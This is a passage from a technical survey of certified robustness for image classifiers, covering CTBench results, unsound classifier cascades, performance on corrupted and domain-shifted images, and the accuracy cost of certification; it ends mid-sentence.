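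Part of the fall in agreement reflects falling accuracy, since networks that are wrong more often have more chances to choose different wrong classes. The accuracy of the ImageNet ResNet-18, for example, dropped from 69.8 to 53.1 per cent over the range of radii. Agreement rose relative to the lowest and highest values that the accuracies allow, although Klabunde and colleagues consider the lower limit unrealistic. When they replaced the final layer of the most robust networks with a newly trained one, the resulting networks agreed more than both the original robust networks and standard ones, which indicates that much of the disagreement arises in the final layer.

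Comparisons with people suggest that robust training changes which images a network gets wrong. In *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (2023), adversarial training raised the error consistency between ResNet-18 and human observers on altered images from 18.6 to about 22.7, where 100 is perfect agreement. The change is small, and the robust networks were less accurate. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested a wide range of models, including adversarially trained ones, and found that models and people still make different errors, even where the best models match or exceed human accuracy.

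### Hard classes

Robust networks could share some errors because certain classes are hard for all of them. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found large differences in accuracy between classes across datasets, architectures and optimisers, and adversarial training seemed to widen them. It attributes the differences partly to classes that look alike. *GF-Score* (2026), which proposes a per-class measure of certified robustness, cites earlier work in which robust accuracy varied by more than 30 percentage points between classes.

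*To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) describes a plausible mechanism, using a simple model with two classes and two kinds of feature: strong ones that survive a perturbation and many weak ones that don't. A standard classifier uses both kinds, but a robust one has to give up the weak features, which raises the error of one class more than that of the other. CTBench does not break its results down by class, so the gaps between classes are unknown for its networks.

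A 30-point gap between classes could explain only a small part of the overlap. Suppose that every network passes a share $p_c$ of the images in class $c$, and that within a class the networks fail independently. Kappa is then

$$\kappa=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_c)}{p(1-p)},$$

where $p$ is the overall pass rate. At CIFAR-10 2/255, $p$ is about 0.61. If half the classes had a pass rate of 46 per cent and the other half 76 per cent, kappa would be $0.15^2/(0.61\times0.39)\approx0.09$, and no other arrangement with a 30-point gap gives more. Even a gap of 60 points would give at most 0.38, well short of the observed 0.68. Most of the shared difficulty must lie in individual images within a class.

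### Training on easy images first

Mao and colleagues suggest using the shared difficulty for curriculum learning (training on easy examples first and adding harder ones later). They did not test this. Radius warm-up is already a kind of curriculum, but it treats all images alike.

The large overlap supports the idea that some images are hard for reasons that don't depend on the training method. Meding and colleagues showed observers pairs of images side by side, one trivial and one impossible for standard networks, and the observers picked the easier one 81 per cent of the time. Impossible images more often contained several kinds of object or showed an object in an odd way. Nobody seems to have run this test with images that are hard for certified networks.

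A curriculum needs a graded ranking of images by difficulty, but the six networks mainly separate them into an easy block and a hard block, and agree little about those in between. If no network of this type can pass the hard images at the given radius, the order of training may matter less than how much weight those images receive in the loss.

CTBench's counts are for test images, so someone would also have to rank the training images. Certifying the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255 took about 320 hours for the six networks together, so the 50,000 training images would take about 1,600 hours at the same speed. Each image's IBP loss would be much faster to compute, but nobody has shown that it ranks images in the same way.

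A recent experiment shows that a single successful run is weak evidence for a method of this kind, although its curriculum concerned length rather than the difficulty of inputs. Xie and Alanwar trained a Mamba model to classify reviews, with a robust loss term covering up to a million repeated copies of a 256-byte passage. They wanted the share of reviews certified with unlimited text to be at least 0.8 times the share certified with none. Training from scratch with this curriculum had succeeded with one random seed, but two further seeds gave ratios of 0.16 and 0.71, both below the threshold that Xie and Alanwar had fixed in advance.

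### Combining certified networks

The six networks' failures overlap only partly. On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255, at least one network succeeds on each of 76.5 per cent of the images, while the best single network succeeds on 64.41 per cent. Combining the networks looks like it could gain about 12 percentage points.

The 76.5 per cent figure relies on the correct labels to pick the right network for each image. A wrong prediction can have a valid certificate, so two networks can be certified for different classes on the same image. Some of the gain may also come from having six attempts. Six runs of a single method with different seeds might produce part of the same gain, but CTBench does not include that comparison.

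A cascade is meant to get around the missing labels. It checks the networks in a fixed order, uses the first one with a certificate, and treats that certificate as valid for the whole cascade. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that this is unsound, even if every individual certificate is correct.

An example with a single input $x$ and a radius of 1 shows why. The cascade first checks network A, which predicts "dog" below 0.5 and "cat" above it. Network B predicts "cat" above $-3$.

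- At $x=0$, A is only 0.5 away from its boundary and has no certificate. B has one, so the cascade answers "cat" and counts the answer as certified.
- At $x=-0.8$, A is 1.3 away from its boundary and has a certificate. The cascade answers "dog".

The second input is within the radius certified at the first, but the answer has changed. B's certificate at 0 is correct, since B predicts "cat" at both points, but it doesn't cover a switch from B to A.

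Mangal and colleagues built an attack that searches for such switches and tried it on existing cascades for MNIST and CIFAR-10. It succeeded on up to 88 per cent of the images that a cascade had classified correctly with a supposed certificate. One cascade had a claimed certified accuracy of 97 per cent but an accuracy of 11 per cent under the attack. A cascade's accuracy under attack was almost always below the certified accuracy of its best single network, so combining the networks had reduced robustness.

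The switch in the example is possible because A already predicts a different class at the original image. Except for the last network in the order, which serves as the default, a network can be exploited only if it disagrees in this way. CTBench's CIFAR-10 networks would give an attacker many opportunities, since each misclassifies at least a fifth of the unperturbed images.

Voting is a sound alternative. If more than half the networks have certificates for the same class, those networks keep that prediction throughout the box, so the majority cannot change. The CTBench counts show how this rule would perform with six equal votes. All figures are percentages of the test images.

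| Setting | At least one passes | At least four pass | All six pass | Best single network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0.1 | 99.07 | 98.31 | 97.43 | 98.52 |
| MNIST 0.3 | 95.48 | 93.71 | 91.80 | 93.95 |
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | 76.50 | 59.13 | 43.11 | 64.41 |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | 47.94 | 32.40 | 22.68 | 35.41 |

In every setting, the vote would certify fewer images than the best single network does alone. Mangal and colleagues propose a weighted vote, which could avoid this loss because giving the best network all the weight would match its result. They use a thought experiment to show that voting can outperform the individual networks, but only if the networks balance diversity and similarity.

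How much a majority vote of three networks helps on three images depends on which images each network fails on. If each network fails on a different image, each passes two of the three and the vote passes all three. If they all fail on the same image, the vote does no better than a single network. If each passes only one image, and a different one each time, the vote passes none. The CTBench networks are closest to the second case, and Geirhos and colleagues expected shared errors to limit ensembles of standard networks in the same way. Mangal and colleagues leave open how to train networks with the right balance of errors for voting.

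Another sound option is to average the networks' logits and verify the result as one large network. The verifier must then handle all six networks at once, which would be difficult because verifying a single CNN7 network can already take 75 hours.

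## How certified networks handle corrupted and shifted images

All the accuracies so far come from test images of the same kind as the training images. In use, a network also meets blurred, foggy and badly lit pictures, and sometimes pictures from a setting that was absent from its training data. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution (OOD). A network can do well on them in one sense and badly in another, so it helps to keep three things apart:

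- Accuracy under corruption is the share of blurred, noisy or foggy images that the network classifies correctly. Measuring it takes no verifier.
- Certification under corruption concerns proofs. A certificate covers the box around one particular image, so a proof for a clear photograph does not carry over to a foggy version of it. The verifier has to start again from the foggy image, and may find only a smaller radius or none.
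- Domain transfer concerns a new source of images, for example when a network trained on slides from four hospitals has to work at a fifth.

### Why a small box does not cover fog

A certificate at 8/255 covers brightening an image by up to 8/255, about 3 per cent of the pixel range. Brightening a photograph by a fifth of the range changes every value by 51/255, more than six times the certified limit. Fog also changes many pixels by a large amount. Even corruptions that affect few pixels can fall outside the certified region. Impulse noise turns scattered pixels black or white, and one such pixel is enough to put the image outside it. Any benefit of certified training on common corruptions is therefore a side effect that only experiments can establish.

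In CTBench, Mao and colleagues offer the intuition that robust training helps in the neighbourhood of the original image, and that global changes such as brightness fall outside it. Distance alone can't explain the difference. On a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves the image a Euclidean distance of about $0.1\sqrt{3072}\approx5.5$, and brightening every value by 0.1 moves it the same distance. But the output of a neuron that averages all the values changes by 0.1 under the brightening and only about 0.002 under the noise, while a neuron that compares neighbouring pixels responds to the noise and not to the brightening. The effect of a corruption therefore depends on which features the network relies on.

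### The OOD ratio

CTBench measures OOD generalisation with a ratio:

$$\text{OOD ratio}=\frac{\text{accuracy on corrupted images}}{\text{natural accuracy}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that the network is as accurate on corrupted images as on natural ones. A network with low natural accuracy has less accuracy to lose, so it can have a higher ratio than another network and still classify fewer corrupted images correctly. For example, a hypothetical network with a natural accuracy of 54 per cent and a ratio of 0.95 classifies 51 per cent of the corrupted images correctly, while one with a natural accuracy of 91 per cent and a ratio of 0.75 classifies 68 per cent correctly. Most users would want the second network despite its lower ratio.

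The second network need not be worse on any image. Suppose that, under corruption, it also still correctly classifies 95 per cent of the 54 per cent that the first network can classify, and 46 per cent of the further 37 per cent that only it can classify. Its accuracy on corrupted images is then $51.3+17.0\approx68$ per cent. It matches the first network on the easy images, and its ratio is lower only because the ratio also counts the harder images that it can classify. As an extreme case, a classifier that labels every image "cat" has an accuracy of 10 per cent on ten equally common classes, with or without corruption, and so a perfect ratio of 1.

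On MNIST this weakness hardly matters, because every CTBench network has a natural accuracy between 98 and 100 per cent, so the ratio nearly equals the accuracy on corrupted images. It matters a lot on CIFAR-10, where the certified networks at 8/255 classify only about half of the unperturbed images correctly. Even if corruption did not reduce their accuracy, the standard network would classify more corrupted images correctly unless its ratio fell below a threshold between 0.53 and 0.59, depending on the certified method. Absolute accuracies would show which network does better on corrupted images, but CTBench plots only the ratios.

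Natural accuracy, the denominator, may be a little too high because CTBench tuned its settings on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, tuning on the test images almost always gave a better trade-off curve than tuning on a separate validation set.

### CTBench on MNIST-C and CIFAR-10-C

MNIST-C applies 15 corruptions to the MNIST test images, including noise, blur, rotation, fog, a stripe of inverted pixels and "canny edges", which replaces a digit with its outline. CIFAR-10-C applies a different set of 15 to the CIFAR-10 test images, each at five levels of severity. None of the CTBench networks was trained on these corruptions.

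Mao and colleagues report that adversarial and certified training both help against blur, noise and pixelation, but do worse than standard training when brightness or contrast changes. Certified training does better than adversarial training on Canny edges and worse on stripes. The training radius made little difference except in a few cases.

The results show no strong link between a method's rank in certified accuracy and its rank in the OOD ratio. This is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because the six certified MNIST networks have almost the same certified accuracy.

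CTBench gives two different accounts of how certified training affects OOD generalisation. Mao and colleagues first write that it improves generalisation over standard training on every MNIST-C corruption except brightness. A few lines later they write that it either greatly improves or significantly worsens generalisation, depending on the corruption, and they refer to "failure cases" in the plural. They say these are usually corruptions on which adversarial training does no better than standard training, and suspect that robustness to them conflicts with adversarial robustness. For CIFAR-10-C they again report a general improvement, although their appendix lists brightness and contrast as weaknesses. The second account fits the details better. With large gains on some corruptions and large losses on others, a single average would mostly reflect which corruptions the benchmark includes.

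### Absolute accuracies on MNIST-C

Mu and Gilmer (2019) introduced the benchmark in *MNIST-C*, which reports absolute accuracies as percentages. They tested no certified networks, but compared a standard network with three adversarially trained ones. Two of these were trained on PGD attacks, and the third on attacks produced by a generative network (GAN).

| Corruption | Standard | PGD, first network | PGD, second network | GAN attacks |
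|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2 | 98.4 | 98.5 | 98.9 |
| Shot noise | 98.3 | 98.1 | 98.2 | 98.4 |
| Glass blur | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.2 | 94.7 |
| Impulse noise | 95.2 | 57.5 | 55.7 | 50.3 |
| Brightness | 97.3 | 44.6 | 10.4 | 31.0 |
| Fog | 91.7 | 65.2 | 50.1 | 62.3 |
| Stripe | 91.5 | 62.5 | 80.2 | 76.3 |
| Canny edges | 67.2 | 79.8 | 80.5 | 82.6 |
| Average of all 15 | 90.7 | 78.8 | 77.5 | 80.0 |

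The adversarially trained networks make more than twice as many errors on corrupted images as the standard one. Canny edges is the only corruption on which all three do better than the standard network. The networks also differ in architecture, but a drop in accuracy from 97 to 10 per cent on brightened digits is too large for that to explain. Natural accuracy is nearly equal across the networks, so the OOD ratios follow the same pattern, at 0.91 for the standard network and about 0.8 for the others.

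Mu and Gilmer cite an explanation from earlier work. MNIST pixels are mostly close to 0 or 1, and an adversarially trained network can become robust by thresholding its input at about 0.5. If the background is 0 and the stroke is 1, no attack that changes pixels by less than 0.5 can push one across the threshold. But brightening the image by 0.6 raises the background to 0.6 while the stroke stays at 1, its maximum. Both are then above the threshold, so thresholding erases the digit, although a person can still read it easily in the brightened image. Thresholding also fails against impulse noise, which switches pixels from one extreme to the other.

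Training for a certificate at a radius of 0.3 rewards the same solution, which may well be why CTBench's certified networks also fail on brightness, though nobody seems to have checked. The broad claim about noise also looks doubtful for MNIST, because in Mu and Gilmer's results shot noise hurts almost none of the networks and impulse noise badly hurts all the robust ones.

The second reported measure, relative corruption error, divides the accuracy a network loses to each corruption by the accuracy the standard network loses, then averages over the corruptions. The standard network scores 100 and the second PGD network 579. The 579 can mislead, because more than half of it comes from brightness alone, where the standard network loses less than two points and dividing by such a small loss makes the ratio enormous.

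### Average certified radius

Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, took up the question of certificates. They worked with randomised smoothing, which classifies by a vote over noisy copies of the image and yields a guaranteed radius $r_i$ for each image. Their measure is the average certified radius (ACR), in which a wrong prediction counts as zero:

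$$\text{ACR}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\cdot\mathbf 1[\text{prediction } i \text{ is correct}].$$

If three images have certified radii of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.9 but the third is misclassified, its radius counts as 0, so the average certified radius (ACR) is $(0.8+0.4+0)/3=0.4$. The ACR equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius.

They sorted the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C by spatial frequency. High-frequency corruptions alternate from pixel to pixel, while low-frequency ones vary slowly across the image. The high group contains Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, pixelation and JPEG compression. The middle group contains four kinds of blur and an elastic distortion, and the low group contains brightness, fog, frost, snow and contrast. They then certified smoothed networks trained with plain Gaussian noise, with SmoothAdv, which adds adversarial training, and with MACER, which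 enlarges the certified radius directly. The table gives the ACR at a noise level of $\sigma=0.25$, averaged over the five severities.

| Training | Clean images | High | Middle | Low | Brightness | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.461 | 0.435 | 0.353 | 0.301 | 0.439 | 0.187 | 0.137 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.519 | 0.479 | 0.427 | 0.325 | 0.451 | 0.222 | 0.175 |
| MACER | 0.539 | 0.501 | 0.436 | 0.344 | 0.477 | 0.232 | 0.185 |

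High-frequency corruptions reduced each method's average certified radius (ACR) by 6 to 8 per cent, while low-frequency corruptions reduced it by 35 to 37 per cent. At the highest severity, low-frequency corruptions reduced ACR by more than half. The drops were larger on ImageNet, where the ACR under Gaussian training fell from 0.600 on clean images to 0.013 on images with fog.

CIFAR-10-C contains only a few low-frequency corruptions, so Sun, Mehra and colleagues also ran a Fourier sensitivity test that does not depend on the benchmark:

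1. Build a wave pattern with a single spatial frequency and a Euclidean length of 1.
2. Multiply it by 4 and add it to, or subtract it from, each test image.
3. Compute the ACR on the altered images.
4. Repeat for every frequency and plot the results as a heat map.

For all three methods, the ACR was high at high frequencies and below 0.3 at middle and low frequencies. The proposed explanation is the training noise. A natural image has most of its power at low frequencies, whereas Gaussian noise has equal power at all frequencies, so relative to the image, the noise mostly corrupts fine detail. The network learns to tolerate changes in fine detail but gets little training on gradual changes across the image.

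### Some of the drop would happen to any smoothed network

Sun, Mehra and colleagues call the drop a shortcoming of the methods. They argue that the low-frequency corruptions are not inherently too difficult, because the best empirically robust networks stay accurate on them. But this argument compares accuracy with a guaranteed distance, and the two can behave quite differently.

Halving an image's contrast makes the smoothing noise twice as large relative to the picture, because the noise itself stays the same size. A network that could undo the contrast change perfectly would face the same problem as on a normal image with twice the noise, and its radius would then halve when converted back to the low-contrast scale. The ACR for Gaussian training at $\sigma=0.5$ on normal CIFAR-10 images is about 0.56, so this ideal network would score about 0.28 on half-contrast images at $\sigma=0.25$.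 That is 39 per cent below the 0.461 for clean images, even though the network handles the contrast change perfectly.

Fog and contrast cause most of the damage in the low-frequency group, and both reduce the picture's contrast. Brightness is in the same group but lowered the ACR by only 5 per cent under Gaussian training, and a uniform brightness change doesn't alter the ratio of noise to picture. Loss of contrast therefore seems to explain the differences within the group better than frequency does. The Fourier test still shows a real sensitivity to low frequencies, because adding a wave doesn't reduce the contrast of the picture underneath.

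ACR also has drawbacks as a measure, and Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) recommend abandoning it in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*. The radius grows steeply as the vote nears unanimity. Raising the winning share from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds as much radius as raising it from below half to 76 per cent. ACR therefore rises sharply when a network improves on images that are already easy. All the specialised training methods they examined gained ACR this way and did worse than plain Gaussian training on hard images.

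The same steepness affects how a drop in ACR should be interpreted. If corruption lowers every vote from 99.9 to 99 per cent, the ACR falls by a quarter but no prediction changes. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an ACR of about 0.095 on CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=0.25$, whatever the corruption. Gaussian training achieves 0.137 under contrast changes, which is not far above that. Sun, Mehra and colleagues chose not to report accuracy, so it is unclear how many of the contrast-changed images the networks still classify correctly.

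### FourierMix

The proposed remedy, FourierMix, trains the network on images changed at every frequency. It takes the Fourier transform of a training image, multiplies the amplitude of each frequency by a random factor near 1, shifts the phases by limited random amounts, and transforms the result back. It blends this with a randomly rotated, shifted or stretched copy. It makes three such blends and mixes them with the original. Hierarchical consistency regularisation (HCR) also adds a penalty when the network gives different predictions for different versions of the same image.

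The table separates the effects of the method's components as far as the experiments allow. "Consistency" is a simpler, existing penalty that compares only noisy copies of one image. AugMix is an older augmentation method that mixes ordinary image edits. All figures are ACR.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C, low group | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.461 | 0.363 | 0.301 | 0.169 | 0.256 |
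| Gaussian noise, consistency | 0.535 | 0.439 | 0.346 | 0.232 | 0.395 |
| AugMix, HCR | 0.520 | 0.437 | 0.369 | 0.249 | 0.390 |
| FourierMix, HCR | 0.535 | 0.460 | 0.384 | 0.261 | 0.397 |

The full method beats Gaussian training by 27 per cent on CIFAR-10-C and by 54 per cent on CIFAR-100-C. Most of this gain comes from the consistency penalty. Even without new augmentation, the simple penalty gains 21 per cent on CIFAR-10-C and practically matches the full method on ImageNet-C. FourierMix without a consistency penalty reaches an ACR of only 0.388 on CIFAR-10-C. Its contribution is clearest in the low-frequency group, where it was meant to help, but the ACR there is still 28 per cent below the clean figure.

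Adapting the network to 500 corrupted images at test time slightly lowered the average ACR, from 0.363 to about 0.357, with each of two standard methods.

A gain on one benchmark may not carry over to another. AutoAugment, a set of learned image edits, raised the ACR on CIFAR-10-C from 0.363 to 0.372 but lowered it from 0.314 to 0.304 on a second set of ten corruptions. FourierMix with HCR did well on both. Mu and Gilmer found a similar limit for ordinary accuracy on MNIST. When they trained on 30 of their 31 candidate corruptions, average accuracy on the one left out rose only from 90.4 to 91.7 per cent. Training on all 31 gave 98.0 per cent. Mao and colleagues suggest using more varied augmentation in certified training as well, but warn that it may reduce certified accuracy.

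### Comparing the two bodies of evidence

CTBench and the smoothing experiments broadly agree that robust networks cope fairly well with fine-grained noise and pixelation, and badly with some changes that affect the whole picture. *Enhancing Multiple Reliability Measures via Nuisance-extended Information Bottleneck* (2023) fits this pattern. Its training method greatly improved accuracy on impulse noise, glass blur and motion blur in MNIST-C, but the brightness and stripe corruptions, which the paper describes as biased towards low frequencies, remained hard.

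The studies agree on little beyond that. CTBench reports accuracy relative to natural accuracy, for networks trained on interval bounds. Sun, Mehra and colleagues report the Euclidean radius within which a prediction is guaranteed, for classifiers that take a vote over noisy copies of the image. A network could classify every foggy image correctly but have tiny radii on all of them, so it would score very well on the first measure and very badly on the second. The results conflict on brightness, which is the worst corruption for CTBench's MNIST networks and one of the mildest for smoothed CIFAR-10 networks.

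Running a verifier on corrupted images with CTBench's released networks would fill part of the gap in the evidence. Sun, Mehra and colleagues expect complete verification to show the same brittleness, but did not test it. Certifying the IBP network on the 10,000 MNIST test images at radius 0.3 took about nine hours. At that speed, certifying it on all 15 corruptions would take roughly 130 hours, though using interval bounds alone would take far less.

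Some smoothing methods pass each noisy copy of an image through a denoiser before classifying it. The denoiser is imperfect, so its output differs from the images the classifier was trained on, which is another kind of shift. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that training the classifier on the denoiser's worst mistakes raised certified accuracy on uncorrupted test images from 89.8 to 92.0 per cent at a radius of 1.25.

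### Transfer to new domains

Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, trained networks on several domains and tested them on one left out of training. Their main dataset for certificates was PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. With randomised smoothing, the ACR in the unseen domain was only about 6 per cent lower than in the training domains. Most of the robustness to rotation, scaling and other geometric changes also carried over.

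The reason seems to be that tolerance of noise transfers to unseen domains. Under Gaussian noise of 0.5, a network trained without noise had an accuracy of 21 per cent in the unseen domain. Adding noise to the training data, which came only from the other domains, raised this to 69 per cent.

The result looks less reassuring next to their experiments with adversarial training, which cover more datasets. Each cell gives percentage accuracy in the training domains, then in the unseen domain. The last column gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255.

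| Dataset | Standard, natural | Adversarial, natural | Adversarial, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 94.7 / 80.2 | 92.8 / 75.3 | 76.0 / 56.7 |
| OfficeHome (household objects) | 77.1 / 58.9 | 72.0 / 52.2 | 52.3 / 34.0 |
| VLCS (photo collections) | 84.3 / 74.6 | 79.7 / 69.2 | 58.8 / 47.1 |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras) | 86.7 / 44.1 | 71.6 / 27.5 | 52.9 / 4.0 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides) | 97.5 / 93.6 | 95.3 / 91.4 | 83.3 / 61.0 |

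Alhamoud and colleagues conclude that robustness transfers. A good part of it did on four of the five datasets, but almost none did on images from unfamiliar wildlife cameras. They did not report certificates for the wildlife dataset, so the 6 per cent figure comes from one of the datasets where more robustness transferred.

Adversarial training did not improve ordinary accuracy in new domains either. The standard network is more accurate on the unseen domain in every row. Its OOD ratio (unseen accuracy divided by familiar accuracy) is also higher on the first four datasets, though only slightly on VLCS, and the two networks are level on Camelyon17. Unlike in most comparisons, the OOD ratio and absolute accuracy lead to much the same conclusion here.

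The tissue slides come closest to a real deployment, since the task is to detect tumours in slides from a hospital that supplied no training data. Natural accuracy fell by only about four points, but certified accuracy fell four times as much as it did on PACS, which a hospital checking only natural accuracy would have missed. Certificates against rotation barely changed, probably because a tissue slide has no right way up.

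Visual similarity did not predict how well certificates transferred. Photographs were the least similar to the other PACS domains by two standard measures, yet certificates transferred best to them, in some tests with a higher ACR than on the training domains. This is probably because the networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which consists of photographs, so the domain was not entirely new to them. *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* (2024) also addresses cases in which a domain shift lowers the ACR, and tries to use the causal structure of the data to remedy this.

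### Certificates for the shift itself

In *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) instead certify accuracy directly under shifts in colour, hue, brightness and saturation. They measure a shift by its Wasserstein distance $\epsilon$, roughly the average amount by which the images have to change to turn the old collection into the new one, so some images may change a lot and others not at all.

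Before classifying an image, their method applies a random change of the same type, for example a random colour shift. Let $\bar h$ be the probability that the prediction is then correct. Their theorem bounds the difference in average accuracy between the original distribution $D$ and the shifted one $\tilde D$:

$$\big|\,\mathbb E_{D}[\bar h]-\mathbb E_{\tilde D}[\bar h]\,\big|\le\psi(\epsilon).$$

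Each original image forms a pair with its shifted version. Random changes turn each image into a distribution of possible images, and if the two distributions in a pair overlap heavily, the network's chances of a correct answer must be similar for both. The function $\psi$ bounds the difference between these chances for a given distance between the two images. Because $\psi$ is concave, its average over all pairs is at most its value at the average distance, and that distance is at most $\epsilon$.

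For Gaussian random changes with standard deviation $\sigma$, the bound on the drop in accuracy is $\psi(\epsilon)=\operatorname{erf}\!\big(\epsilon/(2\sqrt2\,\sigma)\big)$. With $\sigma=1$ and $\epsilon=0.25$, this is about 0.10, so accuracy falls by at most ten percentage points if images change by no more than 0.25 on average. A colour shift of that size could mean multiplying the red channel by $2^{0.25}\approx1.19$ relative to the others.

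The result is much stronger for some shifts. When the random change keeps one colour channel and discards the rest, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 87.1 per cent for colour shifts of any size. The method is also fast, since each prediction needs only one random sample and computing the certificate takes about 25 seconds.

These guarantees cover brightness changes, for which interval certificates are of little use, but they apply only to average accuracy and not to any single image. To use them, one must also know the type of shift in advance and estimate its size. The theory requires that two changes in a row be equivalent to one change of the same type, which is true of colour and brightness changes but not of corruptions in general. Kumar and colleagues leave weather to future work.

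For shifts without a simple formula, researchers have trained a generative network that takes a clean image and a few control values and produces a distorted version. They join this network to the classifier so that an ordinary verifier can check every distortion within a given range of control values. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) included a benchmark of this type, with sheared MNIST digits. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a verifier with a limit of 20 minutes per image certified 76 of 100 correctly classified images against shear at a range of 0.1, but only 4 at 0.2. The verifier may have run out of time on some of the other 96, so they may be robust too. The classifiers had standard training. Certified training might make such proofs easier, but it would have to compute interval bounds through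 the generator as well, and the proofs would still cover only distortions that the generator can produce.

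## What certified robustness costs in accuracy

Certified networks misclassify more unperturbed images than standard networks do. In CTBench, the difference in accuracy ranges from about 0.3 percentage points on MNIST to 43 on CIFAR-10. The table gives natural, adversarial and certified accuracy, in that order, as percentages for some of the CNN7 networks that Mao and colleagues trained. They report only natural accuracy for standard training.

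| Training | MNIST 0.1 | MNIST 0.3 | CIFAR-10 2/255 | CIFAR-10 8/255 | TinyImageNet 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.50 | 99.50 | 91.27 | 91.27 | 47.96 |
| PGD | 99.47 / 98.97 / ≈0 | 99.43 / 93.83 / ≈0 | 88.67 / 72.41 / ≈0 | 78.71 / 35.93 / ≈0 | 46.78 / 33.16 / ≈0 |
| EDAC | 99.58 / 98.95 / ≈0 | 99.51 / 95.02 / ≈0 | 89.18 / 72.42 / ≈0 | 78.95 / 42.48 / ≈0 | 46.79 / 33.16 / ≈0 |
| IBP | 98.87 / 98.27 / 98.26 | 98.54 / 94.30 / 93.80 | 67.49 / 56.10 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.48 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.84 / 19.82 |
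| MTL-IBP | 99.18 / 98.44 / 98.37 | 98.74 / 94.55 / 93.90 | 78.82 / 67.69 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 36.02 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 28.49 / 27.73 |

On CIFAR-10, natural accuracy falls quickly as the radius grows. It is 91.27 per cent with standard training, 78.82 with MTL-IBP at 2/255 and 54.28 with MTL-IBP at 8/255. The task matters even more than the radius. MNIST's larger radius of 0.3 is almost ten times 8/255, but MTL-IBP lowers accuracy by less than a point there, because a change of 0.3 can't hide a stroke in a nearly black-and-white image.

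Some of the accuracy loss comes with any kind of robust training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the MTL-IBP network is 37.0 points less accurate than the standard network, and the PGD network is 12.6 points less accurate. So roughly a third of the loss occurs without any attempt at certification. That share is about a fifth at 2/255 and a tenth on TinyImageNet.

### Unproved does not mean unsafe

Three different gaps can all look like the cost of certification:

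- Lost natural accuracy is the standard network's natural accuracy minus the certified network's. For MTL-IBP at CIFAR-10 2/255, it is 12.5 points.
- Unproved robustness is at most the adversarial accuracy minus the certified accuracy, or 3.3 points for the same network.
- The generalisation gap is the difference between a network's accuracy on training images and on test images. Mao and colleagues found that settings from earlier papers often led to strong overfitting, so they searched for an L1 penalty at which training and validation performance roughly matched.

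A better verifier can only prove robustness that the network already has, and more training data mainly narrows the generalisation gap. Neither helps much if the network misclassifies many of its unperturbed training images.

For PGD and EDAC, nearly all the adversarial accuracy is unproved. The "≈0" entries are based on ten images per network, and the verifier reached its 1,000-second limit on every one. Running it on a full test set at that speed would take up to 116 days. The timeouts show that proofs are hard to find, but they do not show whether a harmful perturbation exists. The sample is also small enough that a verifier able to certify 26 per cent of all images would still fail on all ten about one time in twenty.

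De Palma ran a firmer check on four adversarially trained networks, using the first 500 test images of each dataset and a limit of 600 seconds per image. The verifier certified 1.2 per cent of images on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, none at 8/255 or on ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, but 17.4 per cent on TinyImageNet. These 500 TinyImageNet images seem easier than average, because a certified network scored 32.6 per cent on them and about 28 per cent on the full test set. Still, "≈0" is probably wrong for TinyImageNet, where the radius is only 1/255.

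### Certified networks under attack

Certified networks sometimes match or beat PGD training in adversarial accuracy. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, all six certified networks score between 94.29 and 94.66 per cent, compared with 93.83 for PGD. The difference in attacks can't explain this, because even the certified accuracies of TAPS, CROWN-IBP and MTL-IBP are above 93.83. EDAC scores higher than all six, at 95.02.

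At CIFAR-10 8/255, Mao and colleagues also report that SABR beats PGD, by 36.11 per cent to 35.93. This result is doubtful because the lead is 18 images out of 10,000 and the PGD network looks weak. De Palma trained the same architecture with a ten-step PGD attack and measured 41.62 per cent under AutoAttack, with almost the same natural accuracy as CTBench's PGD network. EDAC's 42.48 per cent is therefore a better guide to what adversarial training can achieve here, and it is more than six points above any certified network.

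In the other three settings, both adversarial methods are more accurate than every certified one. The lead over the best certified network is about 0.4 points at MNIST 0.1 and 4.7 points at both CIFAR-10 2/255 and TinyImageNet.

### From single networks to Pareto fronts

Each certified network in the table is only one point on its method's trade-off curve. Kaulen and colleagues argue that comparing single points can mislead, since a method may look better only because its designers preferred a different balance or tuned it for longer.

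Kaulen and colleagues compare methods by their Pareto fronts. One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both natural and certified accuracy and better on at least one. A method's Pareto front is the set of its networks that none of its other networks dominate. For example, CTBench's IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 has a natural accuracy of 67.49 per cent and a certified accuracy of 55.99 per cent. Kaulen and colleagues found an IBP network with 69.18 and 55.99 per cent, which dominates it, and another with 71.40 and 55.54 per cent, which does not because its certified accuracy is lower. Which of their two networks is better depends on how much the user values natural accuracy relative to certified accuracy.

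To find the fronts, they searched all the settings of each method together:

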